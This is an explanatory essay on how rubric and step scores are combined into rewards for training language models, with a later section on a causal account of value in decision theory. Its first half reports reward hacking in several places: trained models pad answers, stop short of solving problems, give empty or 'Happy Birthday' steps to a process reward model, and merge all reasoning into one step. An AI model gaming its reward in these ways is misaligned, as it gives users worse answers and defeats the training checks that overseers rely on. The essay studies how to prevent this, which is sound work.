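The method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, ProRubric, divides each checklist into two to five groups. A group earns its points only if the reply meets all of its criteria, and its weight is the total weight of those criteria. Let W be this weight, and let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the probabilities of meeting each criterion. If these probabilities are independent, the group's expected points are

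W × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

When the reward is W times the product of the probabilities, the benefit per unit of raising one probability is W multiplied by all the others. In a weighted sum, the benefit is just that criterion's weight, regardless of the other probabilities.

In a group of three criteria worth 10 points each, W is 30. If the model meets each of the other two 90% of the time, raising the third from 0% to 100% adds 30 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 24.3 points. If it meets each of the others only 10% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.3. With a sum, it would add 10 in both cases. The grouped reward therefore gives little credit for an isolated fact in an otherwise failed group and a lot for the last missing criterion in a good one.

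A language model does the grouping once, before training. It also rewrites each group as a short description with a *failure clause*, which names a flaw, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the reply fail regardless of what else it contains. With these changes, appropriateness reached 36.8 and coverage 35.0. The new model answered the question about the baby's fever in 5,277 characters and met both of the doctors' criteria. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

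The groups don't have to be scored all-or-nothing. A version that scored each group on a four-level scale reached 36.3, which is within the variation between training runs. The researchers therefore don't claim that an all-must-hold rule is better than partial credit for a whole group. None of the successful versions scores a single criterion by itself and adds it to the total.

### How far the repair goes

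Even with ProRubric, appropriateness is 17 points below that of the untrained model. The researchers attribute the gap to the sum that remains across groups. In one of their examples, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The 32 criteria for this question become four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 |
| Explaining possible causes | 118 |
| Describing the tests to expect | 36 |
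| Communicating clearly | 20 |

A reply that fails to recognise the emergency can still earn 174 of the 233 points (75%), while a reply that only recognises the emergency earns 25%.

But something besides addition also seems to encourage long, unfocused answers. When the researchers put all the criteria into a single group, no sum remained, yet appropriateness was still only 36.9. The version with one overall rating, which has no explicit sum either, reached 36.7. The single group did give the model less to learn from, since in about two thirds of the sets of eight replies, every reply got the same reward.

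A developer can also combine the repairs. Using groups with a mild penalty for departing from the original model gave an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5. Appropriateness was almost as high as for the sum with a strong penalty, and coverage was better.

The results also differed by domain. For a broader comparison, the researchers scored each reply on whether it dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, avoided padding and distinguished facts from uncertain claims. The table shows how training changed this score.

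| Domain | Trained on the sum | Trained with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Under the medical rubrics, just naming an item earned about a third as much as adding real content. The science rubrics required things like derivations, so naming an item earned nothing, but the model still gained points by adding correct material that nobody had asked for. Regrouping the science criteria without rewriting them helped little, so their wording mattered too.

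It is less clear that the science replies got worse. One judge given no rubric nearly always preferred the trained model's longer replies, while another preferred the untrained model's in 90% of decided pairs. Someone who wants a thorough survey may be happy with the longer replies. On a test of research questions that rewards breadth, the plain sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. The researchers don't know why writing improved. The domains also have different kinds of rubric, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric.

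### Adding up reasoning steps

Partial credit for reasoning has a similar problem. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, usually for correctness. Standard reinforcement learning then credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with a wrong solution to a maths problem. The first three steps discuss how to approach the problem, and the other six try to solve it.

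| Step | Score | Total from this step on | Total after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

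If we ignore the comparison with other replies, training makes steps with a positive total more likely and steps with a negative total less likely. Training on the totals in the third column therefore encourages all three thinking steps and discourages every attempt at a solution, including the correct steps 4 and 6. A model trained on this sum learns to think about problems without solving them, because the complete wrong answer earns 2.54, while stopping after step 3 would earn 2.71 and adding another step of general discussion would earn still more.

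The process reward model correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores here, but a good opening still makes up for a failed solution.

### Taking a minimum by adding

People who use step scores to choose among finished solutions often rank each solution by its lowest score, because one wrong step can ruin an argument. Cheng and colleagues propose using the lowest score in training too. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero.

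Their implementation still adds up rewards. It first multiplies each step's score r by

e^(−r/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + e^(−r₂/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T)),

where T is a positive number called the temperature. These multipliers add up to 1 and are largest for the lowest scores. As T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight and the sum becomes the minimum. The last column of the table uses a T of 1, which gives only a rough approximation, but it already discourages every step, and most strongly the first wrong one. In the main experiments, T was 0.1. The nine reweighted scores would then add up to −0.66, close to the minimum of −0.70.

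The rest of the training code can stay the same because it still adds up one number per step. But each number now depends on the scores of all the other steps, so writing the result as a sum doesn't remove the interaction between steps.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the plain sum collapsed after 25 steps. By step 80, the model's average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps and the score reached 49.3. Rewarding only correct final answers gave 48.3, but took about three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

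Combining the minimum with answer checks on a tenth of the problems gave the best average, 53.3. Almost all of that lead came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 60 to 82.5. Without that benchmark, the three methods are less than a point apart. The combination also came first with two other models, by 2 to 3 points.

Using the minimum stopped the model from exploiting the reward only temporarily. At about training step 270, the model trained only on step scores began to give empty replies or irrelevant ones such as "Happy Birthday". The process reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for an empty or irrelevant step can't reflect whether a solution follows. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this.

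In another version, the rule for comparing replies accidentally penalised those with more steps. The model learned to put everything into one step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps separately. The model could do this because it decides where each step ends, whereas a rubric's criteria are fixed in advance.

### Minimum against mean

Taking the mean of the step scores doesn't stop a model from earning points by adding steps, because extra steps can dilute a bad one. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the mean is 0.67. Adding five easy steps at 0.9 raises the mean to 0.81, while the minimum stays at 0.2.

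Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, compared the two rules on multiple-choice medical questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the test questions without showing it the answers, using a medical process reward model to score its reasoning steps. With the minimum, the reward levelled off at about 0.74 and accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points. With the mean, accuracy ended 0.9 points below its starting level, even though the reward rose higher, almost to its maximum of 1.

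Because this comparison changes only the aggregation, it is stronger evidence than a comparison of complete methods, although it covers only one model and one dataset. Fan, Pu and colleagues also had to supplement the minimum with a rule that gave zero reward to any reply without a readable answer, because training could otherwise favour good reasoning that never reached an answer.

### Faulty scores or missing criteria?

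A different explanation for these failures is that the scores being added are wrong. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *VersaPRM* that process reward models trained on maths are much less useful in other subjects. They weighted votes among 16 solutions by each solution's lowest step score. With the better of two such models, this improved accuracy over an unweighted vote by 4.8 percentage points in maths but by less than half a point in law, philosophy and history. Even the training labels for steps are unreliable. Zeng and colleagues estimate that about 75% of the solutions in their machine-labelled dataset have correct labels, compared with about 80% in PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset that Cheng and colleagues used.

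Faulty scores clearly explain the empty replies, since no sensible marker would give "Happy Birthday" full marks as a step in a proof. But the sum can fail even when the scores are reasonable, as in the nine-step example, where it favoured giving up after step 3.

Rubrics can also fail because they leave something out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar reversal earlier in 2026, in which rubric-based judges preferred the trained model and other judges preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues blamed rubrics that don't mention important kinds of failure. The edits to medical answers also support this explanation, since recommending a needless test did not lower the score when no criterion forbade it.

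One of the medical experiments allows a rough comparison of the two explanations. The researchers added the same criterion to every rubric, which was that the reply should answer the question, stay on topic and suit the user.

| | Original criteria | With the extra criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The extra criterion raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the sum, nearly as much as the 8.9 points from regrouping the original criteria without rewording them. Both explanations seem to be partly right. The comparison somewhat favors the extra criterion, because its requirement is nearly the same as that of the doctors' criteria. The extra criterion also mainly detects padding. The training judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on it, and 82% after the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, but only 57% after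 they deleted the key sentence.

### Criteria that depend on each other

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to criteria that should count only under certain conditions but that a plain sum counts regardless. For example, a reply shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and a missing medical disclaimer matters only if the reply gives medical advice.

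Their method uses a language model to draw a graph for each rubric, with an arrow from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. If q is the probability that a condition holds, the method multiplies the score of a dependent criterion by

q + (1 − q)λ,

where λ is the share of the credit that remains when the condition fails. It is 0.6 for weak conditions, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without the condition. Suppose the judge gives a reply 0.9 for its use of evidence, and accurate facts are a strong condition. If the facts are accurate with probability 0.9, the score becomes 0.83. If that probability is only 0.1, the score falls to 0.25.

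| Aggregation | Average score on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Sum | 66.4 |
| No credit when a condition fails | 64.0 |
| Reduced credit when a condition fails | 72.6 |
| Sum, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 |

These results are for Qwen2.5-7B, and those for a Llama model were similar. On the medical benchmark, rewiring the graph at random made the method slightly worse than a sum, so the particular conditions matter. The last row keeps the sum but changes "uses evidence" to "uses evidence and has its facts right". This redescription recovers just over half of the improvement.

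Removing all credit when a condition fails did worse than ignoring the conditions, probably because judges make mistakes. In hand-labelled cases, this strict rule kept 23% of the credit that replies deserved, while the softer rule kept 65%. The benchmark scores are themselves rubric scores, which can rise while advice gets worse. But in a blind comparison of 250 pairs of replies, people also preferred the new method's replies to the sum's in 73% of the cases where they had a preference.

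### Equal weights, unequal influence

A sum can go wrong even when the criteria are independent. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give each criterion a continuous score for their confidence that a reply meets it. The *gain* of a criterion is the difference between its average score for replies that meet it and its average score for replies that don't. Suppose three criteria have equal weights but gains of 20, 5 and 5. A reply that meets only the first beats a reply that meets the other two, by 20 to 10. The first criterion may have a larger gain simply because it is easier for the judge to check.

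Fan, Wu and colleagues tried to fix this by rescaling the scores so that every gain was equal, but the replies were ranked less accurately. With a Mistral judge, the share of groups of replies in exactly the right order fell from 75% to 70%, even though the rescaling used the correct verdicts, which a developer wouldn't normally have. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random errors in that criterion's scores.

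They had more success limiting extreme scores. Their method splits the scores for a group of replies into a low cluster and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside those two medians to the nearer one. This raised the share to 77%. Training a model with the adjusted scores as the reward raised its result on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 when using the raw scores.

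This improves a sum but doesn't show that a sum is the right rule. The correct order in these tests, by definition, ranks replies by how many criteria they meet, so letting one criterion make up for another can never count as a mistake. Extreme scores also can't explain the medical results, because the judge there gave only yes-or-no verdicts.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat the criteria like exam questions. They estimate how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good replies from bad ones, then find the level of quality that best explains a reply's whole pattern of passes and failures. Two replies with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards, and the effect of one verdict can depend on the others. If the curve that links quality to the chance of passing is logistic, like the one used to model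 choices in RLHF, the method ranks replies exactly as a weighted sum does. Yazdani and colleagues chose a bell-curve version instead, with which the ranking can differ.

Yazdani and colleagues' method beat the usual sum by an average of 1.7 percentage points across four datasets, measured by the share of criteria met. But it assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality. A reminder to drink water may well be a sign of a careful answer in ordinary replies, but once a model has learned to add it to every answer, it is only weak evidence that the rest of the answer is good. They update their estimates during training, which should help, but meeting another criterion still always raises the reward.

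### What stricter rules get wrong

A minimum ignores everything except the worst part. A solution with one bad step and nine excellent ones gets the same score as a solution with ten equally bad steps, so the model earns nothing for improving the other nine. A minimum also treats a mistake that the model later corrects like one it never notices, unless the process reward model accounts for the correction.

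Strict rules are also more sensitive to a judge's errors. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each correct step, independently of the others. A correct solution with ten steps then passes every check 60% of the time, and one with thirty steps only 21% of the time. This rewards the model for writing fewer steps, even when a longer argument would be clearer. If the step scores were added instead, a correct solution would lose only 5% of its points on average.

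Rewarding a reply only when it meets every criterion can also leave a model with nothing to learn from, which is the problem partial credit was supposed to solve. If a model meets each of ten independent criteria half the time, it meets all ten in about one reply in a thousand. Training works by comparing the replies in a set, but more than 99% of sets of eight will contain no success, and the model learns nothing from those sets.

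Minor criteria can also become vetoes. In the car-accident example, the group for recognising the emergency requires the reply to tell the user not to eat or drink. A reply that tells the user to go straight to hospital but omits this advice gets no credit from the group, just like a reply that tells the user to stay at home. People may have thresholds and vetoes of their own, as the kidney interviews suggested, but probably few would want this one.

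The table compares four rules on the eleven criteria from the start of this section. If the reply misses the critical criterion, one of the two conditional rules gives no points for the minor criteria, and the other gives a fifth of their points.

| Reply | Sum | All must hold | Minor points only with the critical one | A fifth of minor points without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the critical criterion, meets ten minor ones | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
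| Meets the critical criterion and two minor ones | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Meets the critical criterion and nine minor ones | 28 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Meets all eleven | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Both conditional rules rank the first two replies correctly and reward the model for each further improvement. But someone has to decide which criterion is critical, and the judge has to score it correctly. If the judge overlooks the referral in a perfect reply, the score falls from 30 to 20 under the sum, to 4 under the softer conditional rule, and to 0 under the other two rules.

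## A causal test of independence

Anyone who groups rubric criteria or adds desert to a list of values has to decide which parts interact. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes using causal knowledge to decide. The value of taking a headache pill depends on whether you have a headache, because the pill relieves headaches. If you learned that the pill does nothing, its value should no longer depend on whether you have a headache. Decision theorists usually treat a utility function as a record of someone's tastes, whatever they are, but Vassend thinks causal facts often limit which interactions the function should include.

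### Conditional value

The *conditional value* of x given y is the amount x adds once y is in place:

u(x given y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

Here is the headache pill with some made-up numbers.

| Situation | Its value | Value with the pill added | Conditional value of the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | −10 | −4 | +6 |
| No headache | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If the pill did nothing, adding it to a headache would turn −10 into −11, and its conditional value would be −1 in both rows. When x is worth the same given any y as it is alone, the definition becomes u(x, y) = u(x) + u(y). Additivity is therefore the special case in which conditioning changes nothing. (Oddie's paradox doesn't arise, because x and y must describe different variables.)

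We subtract the two values instead of dividing them because a ratio depends on where we put the zero. Values of 12 and 4 have a ratio of 3, but if we add 4 to both, the ratio falls to 2. Vassend proves that, under mild conditions, subtraction is the only rule that avoids this problem.

The definition requires a value for "headache" alone, and Brown doubted that such incomplete descriptions have useful values. Vassend lets readers assign these values using whichever decision theory they prefer. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, for example, the value of a description is an average over the ways it could be true, so it depends on probabilities as well as tastes.

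### The condition

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each event to its direct effects, and no loops. Statisticians who use these graphs usually assume the *causal Markov condition*: once we know an event's direct causes, its probability doesn't depend on anything that isn't one of its effects. For example, low air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings, so once we know the pressure, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability of a storm.

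Vassend's condition is the same with the arrows reversed. Once we fix an event's direct effects, its value is independent of everything except its causes. The reversal makes sense because causes make their effects more probable, while good effects make their causes more valuable.

In Vassend's main example, an antibiotic can relieve a patient's symptoms and can cause an adverse reaction. Both affect how long the patient stays in hospital, and all three affect the patient's later welfare. The table adds up the values for a patient who gets relief, has a short stay and ends up with high welfare.

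| Part | No reaction | Adverse reaction |
|---|---|---|
| High welfare | 100 | 100 |
| Short stay, given welfare | 0 | 0 |
| Relief, given stay and welfare | 10 | 10 |
| Reaction or none, given stay and welfare | 0 | −30 |
| Antibiotic, given relief and reaction | 5 | −5 |
| Total | 115 | 75 |

(The paper's text gives the antibiotic's value after a reaction as −15, but its worked total uses −5, as here.)

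The sum follows from the definition of conditional value. The value of all five parts is the value of the antibiotic given the other four, plus the value of those four. Under the condition, the antibiotic's term depends only on relief and the reaction, so we can drop the stay and welfare from it. We then do the same for the remaining parts, each time taking one that no other remaining part causes.

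Some patients have a risk factor for a reaction. Once we know whether a patient has a reaction, the risk factor doesn't affect the value of giving the antibiotic. But it still matters to the decision, because if it raises the probability of a reaction from 10% to 50% and changes nothing else, the expected total falls from 111 to 95.

Suppose we give patients another drug that prevents the reaction. This removes the arrows into the reaction, so we need to revise only the terms for its former causes. In the sum above, that means the antibiotic, whose value now depends only on relief. The condition doesn't determine the new value, so we have to judge it ourselves. Vassend sets it at 2, which makes the total 112. The patient's experience is the same as in the first column, so the drop from 115 comes entirely from this new judgment.

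The full graph has eight yes-or-no variables and therefore 256 combinations, but the condition reduces the number of judgments to 42. For the five variables in the table, it reduces the number only from 32 to 30, because nearly all of them are directly linked.

### Shared effects

The condition works only if the graph includes every effect that two events share. Vassend calls this *value sufficiency* and illustrates it with orange juice and a medicine. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the medicine 5. If they share no effects, they are worth 6 together. If we then learn that they react to cause a side effect worth −20, they are worth −14 together, and the juice's value conditional on the medicine is −14 − 5 = −19.

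If we add the side effect to the graph, we can write the value as 1 + 5 − 20. This redescribes the outcome, but we can check the new description. It is correct only if the juice and the medicine together cause the side effect, and a clinical trial could show that they don't. We have no such test for whether unfairness to Bob belongs in the description of an outcome.

Nobody can be sure of having found every shared effect, and Vassend treats value sufficiency as a tentative assumption. Someone whose values break the condition can therefore always suspect that the graph is missing an effect. Shared effects are very common. For example, the juice and the medicine both affect how the person feels that evening. If the graph includes that feeling, the condition allows the values of the juice and the medicine to interact until we hold the feeling fixed, though it never requires them to.

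### Chains and rewards

Suppose the morning affects the afternoon, which affects the evening, and there are no other arrows. The condition then gives the day a value of

u(evening) + u(afternoon given evening) + u(morning given afternoon).

If we also assume that the value of each period doesn't depend on the next one, we can replace each term with a reward for that period alone. The value of the day is then the morning's reward plus the value of the rest of the day. This is the *Bellman equation*, the recursion behind dynamic programming, without chance or discounting.

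Vassend considers this a justification of the recursion, but it depends heavily on the extra assumption. The condition excludes interactions between the morning and the evening once we fix the afternoon, but it still allows interactions between neighbouring periods, which an ordinary reward for each period can't represent.

The condition can also show that a chain is the wrong graph. Suppose a robot passes three bakeries and its owner wants exactly one cake. Even if we fix what the robot does at the second bakery, the value of buying at the first depends on whether it buys at the third. A chain of purchases doesn't allow this dependence. The chain isn't value-sufficient because it omits the number of cakes in the house, which all three purchases affect. Adding that number to the graph solves the problem, just as remembering earlier purchases did for the reward.

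### Overlapping groups

The terms in the antibiotic sum overlap, since welfare appears in four of them. Bacchus and Grove (2013) study such sums in *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility*, first published in 1995. They call groups of features *generalised additively independent* if a person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same odds for every combination of feature values within each group. As with the earlier gamble test for single features, this holds exactly when value is a sum of one score per group, but the groups may now share features. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) credit the idea, in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, to earlier work by Peter Fishburn, who used a different name for it.

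*GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (Gonzales and Perny, 2005) describes a diner whose choice of starter depends on the main course, and whose main course and wine have to match. Suppose the score for the pairing of starter and main course is 3 for fish soup with steak, 1 for salad with steak, 0 for fish soup with fish, and 2 for salad with fish. The score for the pairing of main course and wine is 4 for steak with red, 1 for steak with white, 0 for fish with red, and 3 for fish with white.

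| Main course and starter | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| Steak, fish soup | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Steak, salad | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Fish, fish soup | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Fish, salad | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

Choosing the soup over the salad adds 2 to the total with steak and subtracts 2 with fish, whichever wine the diner drinks. The main course interacts with both the starter and the wine, but the starter and the wine don't interact once we fix the main course. We can still test the model, because it predicts each of the four totals for steak from the other three.

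Braziunas and Boutilier point out that the scores for a group mean little by themselves. We could add 5 to both starter scores for fish and subtract 5 from both wine scores for fish without changing any total. Salad with fish would then rise from 2 to 7 in its group, above fish soup with steak, which would stay at 3.

Bacchus and Grove also consider a sum with one term for each of the three pairs of features. Every pair can then interact even when the third feature is fixed, so we couldn't discover this form by looking for independent pairs. But the sum still excludes some preferences. For example, the size of the interaction between starter and wine can't depend on the main course.

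In these models the groups come from the person's preferences. In Vassend's they come from the causal graph, and each consists of an event and its direct effects. If we fix everything else, two events can therefore interact only if one directly causes the other or a third event directly causes both. The antibiotic directly causes both relief and the reaction, so relief can partly make up for a reaction, which Vassend finds plausible. (The graphs that Lv and colleagues drew for rubrics look similar, but their arrows show when a criterion counts, not what causes what.)

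### What the proofs establish

Vassend proves that the condition is equivalent to the sum over events and their direct effects, and to a rule for determining independence from the graph. By this rule, two events count as independent if and only if they are independent under every value function that satisfies the condition.

The proof of this last part borrows from probability theory. We reverse every arrow, choose probabilities that fit the reversed graph, and define the value of a description as the logarithm of its probability. Since

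log P(x, y) − log P(y) = log P(x given y),

two things are independent in value exactly when they are independent in probability. Known results about probability then carry over.

Whether people's values should satisfy the condition is a separate question. Vassend derives it from three premises about an event W:

1. Once we fix W's direct effects, its more distant effects don't change its value.
2. If we intervene to bring W about, values stay the same in any part of the graph that the intervention leaves unchanged.
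3. If we intervene to bring W about and fix all its effects, its value doesn't depend on anything else.

We start with W's value given its direct effects, its distant effects and something that is neither a cause nor an effect of W. Premises 2 and 3 let us drop the last of these, and premise 1 then lets us drop the distant effects. We can't drop W's causes in the same way. Premise 2 doesn't cover them, because intervening on W removes the arrows from its direct causes.

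The third premise comes from causal decision theory, which holds that we should choose acts for their causal effects. Premises 1 and 3 are close to the conclusion, so someone who rejects the condition will probably reject one of them. Vassend supports them with examples like the antibiotic and claims only that rational decisions should *often* satisfy the condition. The paper contains no experiments. Vassend suggests that the condition could help infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, which many rewards usually fit, but doesn't try this.

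### History and motive

Vassend's condition allows an event's value to depend on its causes. It is therefore weaker than strict consequentialism, which holds that an event's history doesn't affect how good it is. Under the condition, it can be better for Ann to have the medicine after a fair coin toss than after an arbitrary choice, because the toss is a cause of her having it. The condition is also compatible with a view Parfit describes in *Equality or Priority?*, that injustice lies in how people produced an outcome and not in the outcome itself. Vassend adds that even someone who judges acts only by their motives can accept the condition, because a motive is a cause of the act.

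The theorems limit this freedom, however. Value independence is symmetric, so if the value of A doesn't depend on C, the value of C doesn't depend on A. Suppose A affects C only through B. Under the condition, once we fix B, the value of A doesn't depend on C, and vice versa. A distant cause can therefore matter only if our description leaves out some steps in between.

Whether the condition allows Velleman's view of a good life therefore depends on how we draw the graph. He thought success in politics might be worth more after early struggles in politics than after early struggles in business. The condition allows this interaction if we draw an arrow straight from the struggles to the success, but not if the struggles led to success only through a seat on the local council and we include that seat in the description.

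On the other hand, this result supports the Egyptology objection to average utilitarianism. The happiness of ancient Egyptians is at most a distant cause of a child born today, so it can't affect the value of that child's life once we hold the intervening history fixed.

### Cruelty, desert and equality

Moore's organic unities are harder to fit into a causal graph. When someone enjoys another person's pain, the pain causes a belief and the belief causes the pleasure. The condition allows the belief to make the pleasure bad, but once we fix the belief, the pleasure's value can't depend on whether the pain is real. Moore would accept this, since he thought the cruel state of mind just as odious when the pain is imaginary.

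In Fletcher's example, A takes pleasure in believing that B admires A. This case has the same structure, but the condition's implication is more controversial. B's admiration can affect A's pleasure only through A's belief, so anyone who thinks the pleasure is better when B really admires A must reject the condition.

Desert causes a similar conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) notes that we might call a villain's good health intrinsically bad while agreeing that it is good for the villain. Suppose a week of fine weather makes a villain happy. The villain's character didn't cause the happiness, and nothing directly caused both. The condition therefore requires happiness to add the same amount of value whether the person is virtuous or vicious, with everything else fixed. On Kant's View, happiness added 8 for the virtuous person and subtracted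 4 for the vicious one.

We can't solve this by adding "gets what is deserved" to the graph as a shared effect. It follows from character and happiness by definition, so they don't cause it. If we counted what follows by definition as an effect, we could explain away any interaction, and the condition would exclude nothing.

Vassend replies to a related worry by limiting the condition to things that can stand in causal relations. The truth of utilitarianism can't, so the condition doesn't cover how the badness of a lie depends on it. But a villain's character and happiness both have causes and effects, so this reply doesn't exempt desert. Vassend could still say that premise 3 doesn't hold where desert matters, since the premises are meant for many decisions, not all.

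Equality raises the same problem between people. Parfit imagines a world whose two halves don't know of each other, perhaps because nobody has crossed the Atlantic. Either one half is at a welfare level of 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 145. The first has a higher average, but some people think it is worse. A prioritarian can agree with them and still use a sum. But if the inequality itself is bad, the value of one half being at 200 depends on how the other half is doing. The condition rules out this dependence, because neither half affects the other and nothing directly affects both.

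One response is that inequality is bad only between connected groups. Parfit calls this coherent but implausible, because connected groups are also where inequality has its usual bad effects. He suspects that people who hold this view really object to those effects, or to injustice within a community. *Incas and Aliens* (2016) defends the stronger view that inequality is bad even between unconnected groups, against critics who find it absurd to condemn inequality between us and long-dead Inca peasants or worse-off aliens. People who hold this stronger view would already reject premise 3, so the causal condition gives them no independent reason to change their minds.
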